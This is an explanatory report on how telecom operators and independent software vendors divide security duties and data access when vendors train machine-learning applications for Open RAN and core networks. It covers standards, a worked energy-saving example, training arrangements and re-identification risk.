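# AI components from independent software vendors in telecom networks: security responsibility and access to operator data

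## What vendors supply and how operator data reaches them

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The core network checks who subscribers are, sets up their connections and routes their traffic. Operators, the companies that run these networks and answer for them to subscribers and regulators, now use machine learning in both parts for tasks such as saving energy, steering traffic between cells and finding faults. Some of the machine-learning software comes from independent software vendors, which sell software for the network but make neither its equipment nor the platform the software runs on. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, and the operator holds the data about its network. An operator that buys a model must therefore decide what data the vendor may see and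 who is responsible for what happens to the data on the way to the model.

### The companies involved

The independent software vendor supplies the application. Equipment makers such as Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung build the radios and base station computers. A platform supplier provides the controller software that hosts applications and gives them access to the network. Cloud providers rent out computers for training or running models, and an integrator fits the parts from different companies together and checks that they work.

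One company can fill several of these roles. Ericsson makes equipment and also sells a platform. P.I. Works is a software company, but it supplies the management platform at the British operator VodafoneThree, according to RCR Wireless' *VodafoneThree puts P.I. Works' SMO at the center of network transformation* (2026), an article that P.I. Works sponsored. The operator's own staff can also handle integration. Vodafone (2026) lists new jobs that multi-supplier networks create, including package manager, release manager and integration engineer, and calls for clear ownership boundaries between radio, cloud and IT teams. Cloud providers are already involved too. In an Ericsson-commissioned survey of 50 large operators, 63% used public clouds to access large AI models and to develop and tune models (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN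 operations*, 2026).

### The older arrangement

Traditionally, an operator bought its radio network from one company as a finished product. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body that specifies interfaces between the parts of a radio network, describes these as single-vendor deployments, in which one company provides every component of the base station and its management system and installs digital certificates that lead back to its own root of trust. If that supplier added machine learning, it trained the model and ran it inside a base station that the rest of the network already trusted.

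Current standards still allow this. 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, leaves algorithms and models outside the scope of its specification *38.300v19.3.0*, so suppliers still decide how to design them. *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecoms standards institute ETSI, describes the 3GPP scheme for handing phones over between cells. A base station or the operator's management system may train the model on data that include the location and predicted path of phones, and this information stays within the network, where third parties cannot access it. An operator in this position can inspect little and has few alternatives, but it knows whom to contact when a cell malfunctions. If an outside company trains the model, the data may not stay within the network, and the operator may not have a single point of contact.

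### A walk through an Open RAN

An Open RAN splits the base station into parts that different suppliers can provide, connected by interfaces that the O-RAN ALLIANCE specifies. A radio unit at the mast sends and receives signals. A distributed unit allocates radio capacity among phones from moment to moment, and a centralised unit handles connections and handovers. The distributed and centralised units can run as software on general-purpose servers, and both produce measurements. The O1 interface carries slower, aggregated measurements to Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), the operator's system for managing an Open RAN, installing applications and collecting data. The E2 interface carries more recent measurements to a controller that reacts faster than the SMO.

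The RAN intelligent controller (RIC) is the platform that hosts applications which analyse and steer the radio network, and it comes in two halves. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, set out the division. The non-real-time half sits within the SMO and hosts rApps, which act over a second or longer and can draw on the whole network's counters, alarms, settings and history. The near-real-time half hosts xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to one second on measurements from the base stations beneath them. (Researchers have proposed a further class, dApps, for decisions faster than 10 milliseconds.)

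An xApp can send control actions directly over E2, for example to move a phone to another cell. An rApp reads data and requests changes through R1, the interface between rApps and the platform, and the SMO applies the new settings to the equipment. An rApp can also issue policies, which pass over the A1 interface and limit the choices open to xApps without controlling the radio directly.

Despite the distance, rApps can do harm. An engineering lead at a large North American operator told van der Lande and colleagues that when a site fails, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to fill the gap, and "we just let it run".

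### An energy-saving rApp for 500 cells

In a hypothetical but typical case, a vendor sells an operator an rApp that saves energy across 500 cells. A cell is the area that one radio channel of a base station serves. Some are capacity cells, which add speed at busy times in places where another cell already provides coverage. At quiet times, the operator can switch off a capacity cell and let the coverage cell serve its phones.

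To anticipate quiet times, the rApp predicts each cell's load, the share of its radio capacity in use, for each of the 168 hours in a week. For 500 cells, that makes 500 × 168 = 84,000 predictions. Each is based on 40 weekly records, so the prediction for a cell on Tuesdays between 3 and 4 a.m. uses the load in that hour on 40 past Tuesdays. In the simplest version, the prediction is the average of those 40 loads. The full training set has 84,000 × 40 = 3.36 million records.

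The rApp switches the capacity cell off for any hour when the predicted load is below 20%, so a cell with an average of 14% goes off and one with 26% stays on. A prediction that is too high wastes electricity, while one that is too low moves many phones to a coverage cell that may not have room for them. Because the predictions are based on the records, anyone who can change the records can cause this overload by making the predictions too low, a form of data poisoning.

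Total Telecom reported that Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator, had cut energy use by roughly 17% per cell in its live network using applications on the controller.

### Models in the core and in the operations room

In the core network, models run in the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). According to ETSI, it subscribes to events from the parts of the core that handle registration, sessions, policy and subscriber data, and may contain a component that produces analytics, one that trains models, or both. Its findings can concern a single phone. For example, a phone that appears in an unexpected place or switches repeatedly between neighbouring cells may be under someone else's control. Operations staff also use AI tools that don't interact with the radio equipment. A large language model can read a trouble ticket, send it to the right team and later write up the fix for reuse. The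 North American engineering lead described colleagues asking in plain English how many radios a county needs, with the software writing the database query. Such a tool may need permission to read far more of the operator's records than any single rApp does.

### The kinds of data

The energy-saving rApp needs only hourly load data and a map of which coverage cell lies beneath each capacity cell. Other applications need more data, and how much that data reveals varies widely.

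Cell load and similar performance counters describe equipment rather than people, but hourly figures for a whole network show where crowds gather and which areas have no spare capacity. Radio measurements record signal strength, quality and interference, sometimes for individual phones. The rawest measurements are digitised samples of the signal itself, which contain user information. Mayhoub and colleagues cite this and the large volume of the samples as reasons why operators often process them at the base station. Configuration data cover radio settings, connections, and software and firmware versions, and include enough topology to reconstruct the network as a graph. They contain no subscriber data, but a list of the firmware running at each site would be useful to an intruder.

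Fault data come as structured alarms and as free-text tickets, where people may type a customer's name or address along with the symptoms. The most sensitive data are subscriber records, location, and the signalling messages that phones exchange with the network when they connect or move, since these messages can reveal a subscriber's identity and whereabouts. In an Open RAN, the A1 interface can carry "enrichment information", which is context that the radio network does not have. The only type that the O-RAN specifications explicitly define is the location and velocity of phones.

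### The life of a model

A model passes through the same stages whoever builds it, and a vendor may take part in any of them.

| Stage | In the energy-saving example | Where the vendor may take part |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The SMO gathers hourly load from 500 cells | Specifies the counters; may receive a copy of the data |
| Prepare | Someone fills gaps, drops hours with outages and puts load on one scale | May write the cleaning code, and may run it on its own computers |
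| Train | A program computes predictions for 84,000 cell-hours | May do all of it, on its own premises, in a cloud or on the operator's systems |
| Test | Someone compares predictions with weeks left out of training | Tests before release; the operator can test again |
| Deploy | The operator installs the rApp through the SMO | Signs and delivers the package |
| Infer | The rApp compares each prediction with 20% and requests switch-offs | No part if the rApp runs wholly on the operator's platform; a constant part if the vendor hosts it |
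| Retrain | New weeks of records come in and the predictions change | May retrain and send updates for as long as the contract runs |

According to ETSI, data preparation can include rescaling numbers, reducing many input variables to a few, and, for text, removing private data or replacing names with pseudonyms. A vendor that does this work receives the data before anything has been removed. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, usually to minimize some measure of error, and testing measures the error on data not used in training. ETSI adds that a new model may need a separate test bed because telecoms networks are critical infrastructure.

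The location of this work is largely open. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, training usually takes place in the SMO because it has a view of the whole network. But 3GPP's *AI/ML management use cases and requirements* allows the training function to be separate from the function that uses the model, or external to it. The training environment (the computers, storage, code and accounts used to prepare data and train a model) can thus belong to the vendor or to a cloud provider the vendor hires. The operator receives the result at deployment, when O-RAN rules require the vendor to sign the application and the SMO to validate the signature. A valid signature establishes who issued the package and that nobody has altered it since, but it provides no information about the data used to train the model.

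An operator can hand over a single file of records for a model that is trained once, but this is becoming less typical. In the survey by van der Lande and colleagues, 72% of operators expected software-as-a-service, in which the customer subscribes to software that the supplier keeps up to date, to become the main way of licensing rApps as their automation advances. The consultants say this is because such applications increasingly depend on continuous retraining, fresh training data and rented computing power. If the consultants are right, operator data will flow to vendors for the life of the contract. The 72% figure should be discounted somewhat, because Ericsson commissioned the survey and all respondents worked at operators that already had radio automation in production, pilot or development.

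### Who is buying

AT&T (2025) announced in July 2025 that an outside developer's rApp had optimised its live network, a first for any operator. The application runs on Ericsson's SMO and uses network telemetry and goals set by policy, according to RCR Wireless' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). Ericsson specified in its release that the rApp was there to make changes, so it did more than report. btw.media has described AT&T's work with Aira, a small Californian company whose rApp adjusts network traffic automatically.

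The supply side has grown quickly since the AT&T announcement, when Ericsson counted just over 60 members in its rApp programme. By May 2026 the programme had 89 members, including 68 software vendors, and its directory listed 88 rApps (TechAfrica News, 2026). In November 2026, *From rApps to autonomous networks* (Pearce, 2026) presented an rApp that Forsk and Rimedo Labs had built together for Ericsson's platform, so a single application involves three suppliers, not counting the cloud provider. Samsung also separates applications from the platform. According to RF Globalnet's *VIAVI Demonstrates rApp Interoperability With Samsung Non-RT RIC*, the test-equipment company VIAVI has integrated an rApp with Samsung's controller.

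A directory listing doesn't show that an operator has deployed the application, though, and the wider market is more cautious than the directory suggests. Analysys Mason (2026) found in July that 24% of operators had adopted Open RAN from a single supplier and only 8% from several, the same multi-supplier share as a year earlier. The share of operators using outside applications could be higher than 8%, since an operator can run a vendor's rApp over radios that all come from one maker. However, ABI Research's *Vodafone's Spring 6 Network Strategy Signals a Hard Reset* argues that operators value interfaces such as R1 mainly because they can use them to write their own rApps. Computer Weekly's *Vodafone chooses Ericsson as exclusive RAN supplier across key territories* reports that Vodafone chose Ericsson's platform together with a set of rApps, including some for energy efficiency.

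One reason to stay with the large makers, a director at a Western European operator told van der Lande and colleagues, is that their rApps give better results because their algorithms are more mature and have had extensive data to learn from. A small vendor that lacks such data has more reason to ask each customer for theirs.

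## Assigning security duties between operator and vendor

When a vendor receives 3.36 million load records to train the energy-saving rApp, someone has to secure the copy, clean the data, run the training and record what changed. If the operator and vendor divide these jobs before the data is transferred, the operator will find out faster which job went wrong, and whom to contact, should the finished rApp switch off the wrong cells.

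A useful division of security duties names, for each task, the company that does the work and the company that is accountable for the result, which may be different. Operators can start from several lists published by standards bodies and security agencies, but each list needs additions before it fits a model that a vendor trains.

### The O-RAN role table

For an Open RAN, the obvious list of roles is the table in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025, version 5), which catalogues threats to such networks. Eight of the table's thirteen rows form four pairs of a supplier and an administrator: one pair each for network hardware, network functions (the software that does the work of the controller and the base station), the hardware of the underlying cloud, and the software of that cloud.

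Each pair divides security duties in much the same way. The supplier ensures that the product can be configured securely and logs events in a form the operator can collect. It also looks for vulnerabilities and fixes them. Makers of network hardware and network functions also test their products against the 3GPP and O-RAN test plans. The administrator configures the product, installs patches according to the supplier's guidance, reads the logs and reports any new weakness to the supplier.

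There is no row for rApp vendors, but the one for network function vendors is the closest match. If an outside researcher finds a flaw in the energy-saving rApp's code, the vendor is responsible for providing a channel for the report and for writing, testing and delivering a patch. The administrator installs the patch, and a system integrator checks that it has not broken another part of the network or introduced a new vulnerability.

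The O-RAN ALLIANCE describes the operator as the company that offers network services and holds a licence for its spectrum, and assigns it no security duties in that role. An operator acquires duties by taking on other roles, and it may hold seven of them: orchestrator, integrator, tester and the four kinds of administrator. If it outsourced all seven, it would have no named security duty under the O-RAN ALLIANCE's role descriptions.

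For machine learning, the larger omission is training. No role in the table covers training a model, preparing its data or storing the data afterwards, and the existing roles can't be extended to cover these tasks. Patching fixes faults in the code, but data poisoning can cause an overload even if the code is flawless and the vendor performs every duty in its row.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE also assumes that administrators, integrators, operators and orchestrators are trustworthy and know how to manage the system securely. It doesn't list vendors, although a vendor that trains a model does much of what an administrator does, since it decides who may open the operator's records and configures the machines that hold them. The O-RAN ALLIANCE further assumes that external systems protect the passwords and keys they store. If the vendor keeps the key it uses to collect hourly load data from the SMO,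 the O-RAN ALLIANCE assumes in its analysis that the key is safe and assigns nobody to protect it.

Every threat model relies on assumptions, but in the same document the O-RAN ALLIANCE commits to zero trust, a security approach that checks every request and never grants access based on location or ownership. An operator that intends to follow this approach should turn both assumptions into tasks, each with a named owner.

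Later versions appear to leave the roles unchanged. Version 8 adds evasion attacks, which use inputs crafted to fool a trained model, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026). Version 9 adds threats to security configuration and a way to record the risk that remains once the required controls are in place, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026). Neither summary mentions a change to the roles, and a new role for training would be significant enough to include. Even a new role would not bind anyone by itself, because the O-RAN ALLIANCE has reclassified the document from a specification to a report on the grounds that it contains no binding requirements.

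The binding requirements are in a separate specification, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's summary of them also leaves some duties unassigned. The vendor must sign the application and supply a list of its software components. Secure sourcing of data and prevention of data poisoning are also mandatory, but the summary does not assign them to any company.

*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) points to a related gap in the O-RAN guidance on how operators should procure and install third-party xApps, rApps and models, and on exactly what these components may do once installed. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has since published specifications for the application package and for onboarding procedures. These govern the delivery of a finished application, which happens after training is complete.

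### What the cloud model adds

Cloud customers have faced a similar problem for longer, and they use a shared-responsibility matrix to address it. *Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations*, a 2022 paper by the US security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends the same approach and reproduces a matrix from Microsoft. Such a matrix lists the layers of a system, from the building up to the data, and shows who secures each one under each type of service.

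The division of security duties depends on the type of cloud service. A customer that rents bare computing power (infrastructure as a service) secures the operating system and everything above it. With platform as a service, the provider also takes over the operating system. With software as a service, the provider runs the application too, and the customer is responsible mainly for its data and user accounts. According to NSA and CISA, the customer is "always accountable" for the security of the deployment, whatever the service, because it owns or controls the data. It must also make sure that the service agreement specifies each party's duties.

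This works well for two companies, but an rApp can easily involve three. Suppose the vendor rents cloud computers to train the model. The vendor is then the cloud consumer, while the operator still owns the load records. NSA and CISA treat the consumer and the data owner as one company, so their rule no longer identifies a single accountable party. The cloud provider's contract is with the vendor, and the operator may have no right to ask the provider questions.

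The layers in the cloud matrix also fit poorly. Even if a cloud provider locks the building, patches the machines and encrypts the disks, a vendor employee with a valid account can still change the load figures. An operator needs extra rows for data cleaning, training and keeping records of both. It should still follow the cloud practice of drawing up a new division of duties for each type of service, which here means for each place where training could happen.

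### Developer, system operator and data custodian

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) comes closer, because it is a European standard written for AI. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it. It assigns duties mainly to three roles: developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who build the model into their own infrastructure or maintain it there; and data custodians, who control data permissions and look after data integrity.

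One company can hold several roles. If the operator trains the energy-saving model on its own systems with the vendor's code, the operator is developer, system operator and data custodian, and the vendor is also a developer. If the vendor trains the model, the vendor is the developer and the operator is the system operator. Custody is harder to assign in that case, because the operator remains custodian of the records in the SMO but the vendor decides who can open or edit its own copy. ETSI allows for several custodians and gives the example of data from different sources, such as the deploying company and public databases. The operator and vendor have to settle for themselves how to divide custody when each holds a copy of the same records.

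Many individual duties are clear. Developers must create separate environments for development and tuning, give people only the access they need, and keep non-public training data inside those environments. They must also keep an audit trail of models and datasets and test a system's security before releasing it. System operators must assess any outside provider they work with, run their own tests before deployment, and log what the system does. Data custodians must check that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the data. Some provisions are only recommendations. For instance, ETSI says developers "should" make their design and maintenance documentation available to system operators, so a vendor could decline and still meet the standard.

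ETSI groups the duties under thirteen principles and lists the roles primarily responsible for each. The division is less clear at this level, because ETSI assigns eleven of the principles to two or three roles together. It assigns only one, on documenting data and models, to developers alone, and lists no primary role for the one on communicating with users.

Developers, data custodians and system operators share the duty that matters most for preventing poisoning. Each must check and sanitise data, according to its access to the data and where the data are stored. They must repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Tying the duty to access is reasonable, since nobody can check records they can't see. But when training moves to the vendor, the operator checks less, and nothing guarantees that the vendor will check enough to make up the difference.

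ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes no telecom example among its main scenarios, though one might have helped. The closest scenario involves a mid-sized software company that takes an openly available model, trains it further on extra datasets and hosts the result as a fraud detection system. That company both trains and runs its system, whereas the rApp passes from the vendor to the operator between those two steps.

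### The energy-saving rApp as a RASCI chart

A RASCI chart is a simple way to combine these lists. Each row is a task, each column is a company or team, and the letters show what each of them contributes:

- **R**, responsible: does the work.
- **A**, accountable: answers for the result and has the authority to approve or reject it.
- **S**, supports: supplies tools, people or information to whoever does the work.
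- **C**, consulted: gives advice before a decision.
- **I**, informed: hears about the decision or result.

Several parties can share the work on a task, but exactly one should be accountable for it. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability*, a paper from Virginia Tech, proposes a chart that assigns these roles for Open RAN. It argues that when a network moves from one supplier to several, differences between the suppliers' security testing frameworks can leave risks that nobody covers.

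The chart below applies the method to the energy-saving rApp. ETSI does not use RASCI letters, so the entries are an interpretation of its provisions and of the O-RAN roles. A question mark means the published guidance could support naming either company as accountable.

| Task | Operator trains: operator | Operator trains: vendor | Vendor trains: operator | Vendor trains: vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
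| 1. Choose and export the load data | A, R | C | A, R | C |
| 2. Guard the training copy and delete it afterwards | A, R | I | A? | R, A? |
| 3. Clean the records | A, R | S | C, A? | R, A? |
| 4. Secure the training environment | A, R | C | A? | R, A? |
| 5. Train the model and record how | A, R | S | I | A, R |
| 6. Test the model before it goes live | A, R | S | A, R | S |
| 7. Install the rApp and limit its permissions | A, R | S | A, R | S |
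| 8. Watch predictions and switch-offs | A, R | C | A, R | C |
| 9. Respond to an incident | A, R | S | R, A? | R, A? |

When the model is trained at the operator, the division of duties is simple. The vendor writes the code, explains it and helps with tests, and the operator is responsible for everything that happens on its own machines. When training moves off those machines, four tasks no longer have a clear owner: protecting the copy of the data, cleaning the data, securing the training environment and responding to incidents.

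The training copy is easy to forget because the original is still in the SMO. Under the ETSI standard, a company that decommissions a model must involve the data custodians and delete the data securely, but a vendor that retrains the rApp every week for five years doesn't decommission anything in that time. Unless someone sets an earlier deletion date, the vendor could hold five years of load data, even though a record has no further use after 40 weeks in the simplest version of the rApp.

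The way data is cleaned can decide whether a cell stays on. Suppose that for one cell, in the hour from 3 a.m. on Tuesdays, 8 of the 40 records are blank because the counter failed, and the other 32 average 24%. If the cleaning code leaves out the blanks, the prediction is 24% and the cell stays on. If the code fills the blanks with zeros, the prediction is 32 × 24% ÷ 40 = 19.2%, which is below the 20% threshold, and the rApp switches the cell off. The vendor can object that the operator exported blanks without explaining them, and the operator can reply that no competent programmer would read a blank as an empty cell. If one team both exports and cleans the data, it can decide within an afternoon how to treat the blanks.

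The published sources differ on who is responsible for securing the training environment. ETSI's developer duties imply that it is the vendor, which builds the environment and controls its accounts, while NSA and CISA's rule implies that it is the operator, which owns the data. If the vendor has hired a cloud provider, a third company hosts the machines.

Incident response is divided between the operator and the vendor. If coverage cells overload one night, the operator can switch the capacity cells back on and return to an earlier version of the rApp. ETSI recommends that system operators be able to restore a known good state for such cases. But the vendor holds the cleaning scripts, access logs and training records needed to find the cause. ETSI requires both developers and system operators to have an incident plan, so there will be two plans, and possibly nobody to lead a joint investigation.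 NSA and CISA warn of a similar problem across Open RAN. When parts from different suppliers are incompatible, the operator may have to bring several suppliers together to establish who should fix the problem, and may make fewer security changes if that takes too much effort.

Task 5 still has a clear owner, since the documentation principle applies only to developers, but the operator may never see the record. The operator also remains responsible for testing, and it can withhold some weeks of load data from the export so that the vendor's model is not trained on them.

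A real chart needs more columns than this one because other parties are involved. The platform supplier validates the rApp's signature, an integrator may install the rApp, and either arrangement may include a cloud provider.

### Who should answer for the training

The question marks reflect a real disagreement. Official guidance gives some support to the view that the operator should answer for everything, and there are also practical reasons for it. The operator chose the vendor, decided to export the records and gave the rApp permission to switch off cells. It can also stop the rApp at once. Subscribers who lose service will blame the operator, and most will never have heard of the vendor. In the risk method that the O-RAN ALLIANCE uses, outsourcing security work counts as sharing a risk with a third party, which implies that the operator keeps part of the risk.

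But an accountable operator still cannot see what happens on the vendor's computers. If a contractor there edits the load records and causes an outage, the operator has to answer for it but had no means of preventing the edit. A vendor that expects the operator to take the blame also has less reason to spend money on protecting the records. A large operator with several vendors to choose from can fairly be expected to insist on access logs or train the model itself, but a small operator may have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without.

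The argument for making the vendor responsible for security is that, when it trains the model, only it can see who logged in, which records the cleaning code changed and which version of the data was used. On this view, the company that can prevent a failure should answer for it. No major standard makes the vendor solely responsible, but ETSI's developer duties tend to place responsibility for work before release on the vendor.

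Security duties don't all fall to the vendor, because it also has a limited view. It sees only the records it receives, so it cannot easily tell a quiet cell from a broken counter or notice that someone altered the figures before export. It also doesn't control how the operator uses the result. If the operator raises the switch-off threshold from 20% to 30%, a cell with a predicted load of 26% that used to stay on will be switched off, even though the model hasn't changed. This is presumably why ETSI also requires system operators to assess their providers and test before deployment.

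Another view, taken in the Virginia Tech paper, is that which company is accountable for a task matters less than having only one. If the operator and vendor are both accountable for cleaning the data, each can assume that the other has checked it. The ETSI standard gives the same data-checking duty to three roles, which shows how easily this overlap arises. The paper offers its chart as a starting point for talks among the companies involved, and the chart has not yet been shown to solve the problem.

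One objection is that a failure can involve more than one row of a chart. In the case of the blank records, the operator exported what the counters produced, the vendor filled the gaps as its procedure required, and the training program averaged correctly. All three tasks could pass inspection while the prediction was wrong. A chart can make this worse if people use it to show that a problem belongs to someone else. The remedy is to treat each handover as a separate task. Someone at the operator has to explain what a blank means, and someone at the vendor has to confirm that the code treats it that way.

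Much of the dispute goes away once both sides specify to whom each company is accountable. The operator answers to subscribers and regulators for the network, wherever the AI component was trained. The vendor answers to the operator for work done in the vendor's own environment. These responsibilities are compatible, and the rule of one accountable company per task still applies. Law and contract determine whether the vendor also has obligations to regulators or must pay for an outage.

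### Splitting the contested tasks

The four contested tasks need to be split, because each combines work that only the vendor can do with decisions that only the operator can make.

| Contested task | The vendor is accountable for | The operator is accountable for |
|---|---|---|
| Guard and delete the training copy | Who opens the copy, and deletion by the agreed date | Exporting only the agreed data, setting the date and asking for proof of deletion |
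| Clean the records | Every record that its code drops, fills or changes | Explaining known faults in the data and approving the cleaning rules |
| Secure the training environment | Accounts, separation from other customers' work, and any cloud provider it hires | Approving the environment before the first export |
| Respond to an incident | Preserving its logs and training records and handing them over in the agreed time | Restoring service and leading the investigation |

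One company is now accountable for each half, and it has the means to do the work. The operator leads the investigation because it sees the effects first and can bring in the other suppliers. This works only if the vendor must hand over its records by a deadline, because an operator that waits three weeks for access logs has to investigate without that evidence in the meantime.

The entries should also be specific enough to check. "The vendor ensures data quality" is too vague. A better entry requires the vendor to report how many records it dropped or filled, why, and which cells were affected. The total alone is not enough, because the effect depends on how the changes are distributed. If the vendor changed 33,600 of the 3.36 million records, or 1%, the changes would hardly matter if they were spread evenly. But if the code filled 8 blanks with zeros for each of 4,200 cell-hours, as in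 the example above, the same 1% could distort 5% of the 84,000 predictions.

To draw up such a chart, an operator can follow the model from data collection to retraining and list every point where data or software changes hands. It then fills in the letters for each place where training could happen. Any row with no A, or with two, needs to be split or needs a decision on who holds the A. Each remaining A should be assigned to a specific job title, not just to "the vendor", so that it is clear whom to call at any hour.

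The chart also needs review whenever the arrangement changes. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model, with new security tests, and requires a new threat review when someone changes a setting at any stage. If a vendor moves its training to a different cloud provider, the rApp it delivers may look the same from the SMO, with the same name and a valid signature, but different people will have access to the load records and a different company will guard the machines.

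## Choosing where to train and what data the vendor may see

The operator could avoid the dispute over the four contested tasks by keeping the load records and running the vendor's training code itself. But many vendors would rather receive the data, and some operators lack the staff to train the model. Where the training happens also determines who can read the records and who can change them.

### What each side wants

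A vendor wants records from many networks so that its models also predict well in places that were not in the training data. An rApp trained on data from one operator's 500 cells may have had no examples of a ski resort in February or a port on the day a cruise ship docks. The vendor also wants to keep its methods private. If its training code runs on an operator's computers, the operator's staff could copy the code or show it to a rival bidder.

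The operator wants to protect its subscribers, its plans and its bargaining power. A competitor could use the hourly loads to work out where the operator will probably build next. A vendor with five years of records and the only working model is hard to replace, so it can charge more at renewal.

The data can also contain equipment makers' secrets. Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN*, point out that the maker of a base station component may not want its internal data to reach an xApp from a vendor it has no reason to trust. They work for Rakuten, Nokia and Qualcomm, so they know this concern firsthand.

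### Five training arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can read the records | Who can change them | Main costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the operator's environment | Operator staff | Operator staff, and the vendor's code while it runs | Computers, and staff who can run training | Sensitive data, or a model that is easy to train |
| Vendor workspace hosted by the operator | Operator staff and named vendor staff | Both, within limits the operator sets | Accounts, monitoring and checks on whatever leaves | Data the vendor must explore but should not keep |
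| Export of a fixed data set | Anyone the vendor admits | The vendor, in its own copy | Preparing the export once; checking deletion later | Trials, and models that rarely need retraining |
| Continuous feed to the vendor's cloud | Anyone the vendor admits, for as long as the feed runs | The vendor, in every new batch | Little work at first; growing dependence on the vendor | Frequent retraining for an operator without the staff |
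| Federated learning | Each participant reads only its own | Each participant changes its own; whoever runs the server can change the shared model | Computers at every participant, and coordination | Several operators that want a shared model but will not pool records |

When training happens inside the operator's environment, the operator's staff run the vendor's program and the vendor sees no records. Faults then take longer to fix, because if the program stops at a missing counter value, the vendor has only an error message to work from. The operator can help by supplying a few hundred invented records with the same format and kinds of missing values as the real ones. It should also block the program's internet access, since code that can read 3.36 million records could otherwise send them out.

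In a hosted workspace, vendor employees log in and look at real records. This is often how data scientists discover, for example, that a blank value means a broken counter. The operator blocks downloads and inspects anything the vendor wants to take away, such as charts, code and the finished model, but anyone can still photograph a screen. A hosted workspace does little to hide the vendor's methods, because its code is still on the operator's machines.

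A fixed export is simple and small. At 20 bytes a record, the load records take up about 67 megabytes, so they fit on any memory stick and an extra copy could easily go unnoticed. However, the operator knows exactly what it sent and can keep an identical set to compare with the vendor's. A model trained on the export becomes outdated as traffic changes.

A continuous feed keeps the model current by sending 84,000 new load records a week, and it suits software sold by subscription. It is also the hardest arrangement to undo, because the operator can stop the feed but can't take back the data already sent. Adharapurapu and colleagues describe one leak path, in which enrichment data pass from the A1 interface through an rApp to a third party's cloud, which stores them for a long time. The vendor can also alter any week's records before retraining the model.

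### How federated learning works

Federated learning trains a shared model without moving the participants' records. A central server sends every participant the same starting model. Each participant trains it on its own records and returns only the new parameters. The server averages these, usually giving more weight to participants with more records, and sends out the result for another round. This repeats until the shared model is good enough.

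The participants in federated learning can all belong to one network. *Physically Constrained Federated Additive Models for O-RAN SLA-Risk Prediction* (2026) uses measurements from seven testbed base stations, each acting as a participant. An rApp combines their updates, and the xApp that runs the finished model never receives the raw training data. Participants can also be outside the operator. According to *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025), the core network's analytics function can train a model jointly with an application that the operator doesn't host, with a gateway function between them. 3GPP calls this vertical federated learning. The two sides typically hold different data about the same cases. For example, the operator might record connection quality while a video service records picture quality.

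If a vendor wants to learn from many networks, the operators would be the participants and the vendor would run the server. Suppose it wants a shared load prediction for new suburban cells, which have no history of their own. Operator A has 300 suburban cells with an average load of 14% at 3 a.m. on Tuesdays, and operator B has 100 with an average of 26%. The weighted average is (300 × 14% + 100 × 26%) ÷ 400 = 17%. This is below the 20% threshold, so the rApp would switch off B's new cells at an hour when similar cells in B's network stay on.

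Better methods reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *A Differentially Private Federated Proximal Optimization Framework for Customer Churn Prediction*, Sana, Chakraborty and Islam (2026) used one that limits how far each participant's model drifts from the shared one. They used it to predict which telecom customers would leave. On a data set of 100,000 customers, the federated neural network was 91.95% accurate, against 91.57% for the same kind of network trained on pooled records. On a second set of 7,043 customers, the federated network was less accurate than the pooled one, at 79.03% against 81.24%.

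The same experiment offers some evidence against pooling data. A simple statistical model trained separately for each participant beat the same type of model trained on everyone's records, by 93.09% to 92.10% on the larger data set and 84.29% to 83.51% on the smaller. A vendor could fairly object that the four participants were groups of customers from the same data set, divided by how long they had been with the company, rather than separate operators. An extra year as a customer changes the data less than a ski resort does.

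Federated learning also takes more resources than a single export, because every participant needs computing power, compatible data and roughly the same software. For older equipment that can't train a model, Adharapurapu and colleagues propose a proxy that does the training inside the same trust boundary.

Keeping the records local does not make them private either. Sana and colleagues note that attackers can reconstruct sensitive information from model updates. In the suburban example they would not need to reconstruct anything, because A's update is its average and its number of cells. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined total, would hide A's figures from the vendor. But if A and B are the only participants, B can subtract its own figures from the total to get A's. A participant can also send a false update to skew the shared model.

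### Why pseudonyms do not hide people

Where to train and what data the vendor may see depend largely on whether the records concern equipment or people. Before sharing subscriber records, operators often replace names and numbers with pseudonyms, which are arbitrary codes that stay the same for each person. The records therefore still show each person's pattern of movement.

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) measured how distinctive people's movements are, using three months of call records from a million people. Each record contained a code for the person, an hour and an antenna. Two random points from a person's records, each an hour and an antenna, singled out 69% of people, and four points singled out 98%. An attacker could assemble four points from a home address, a workplace and two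 dated social media posts.

Some researchers think people are harder to single out in a larger data set. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a data set of about 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the method behind that estimate on data where they could check the result. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. This is an extrapolation, and the lower limit they could derive is only 22%, though a fifth point raises that limit to 87%. For comparison, the United Nations' centre for humanitarian data accepts a risk of 5%.

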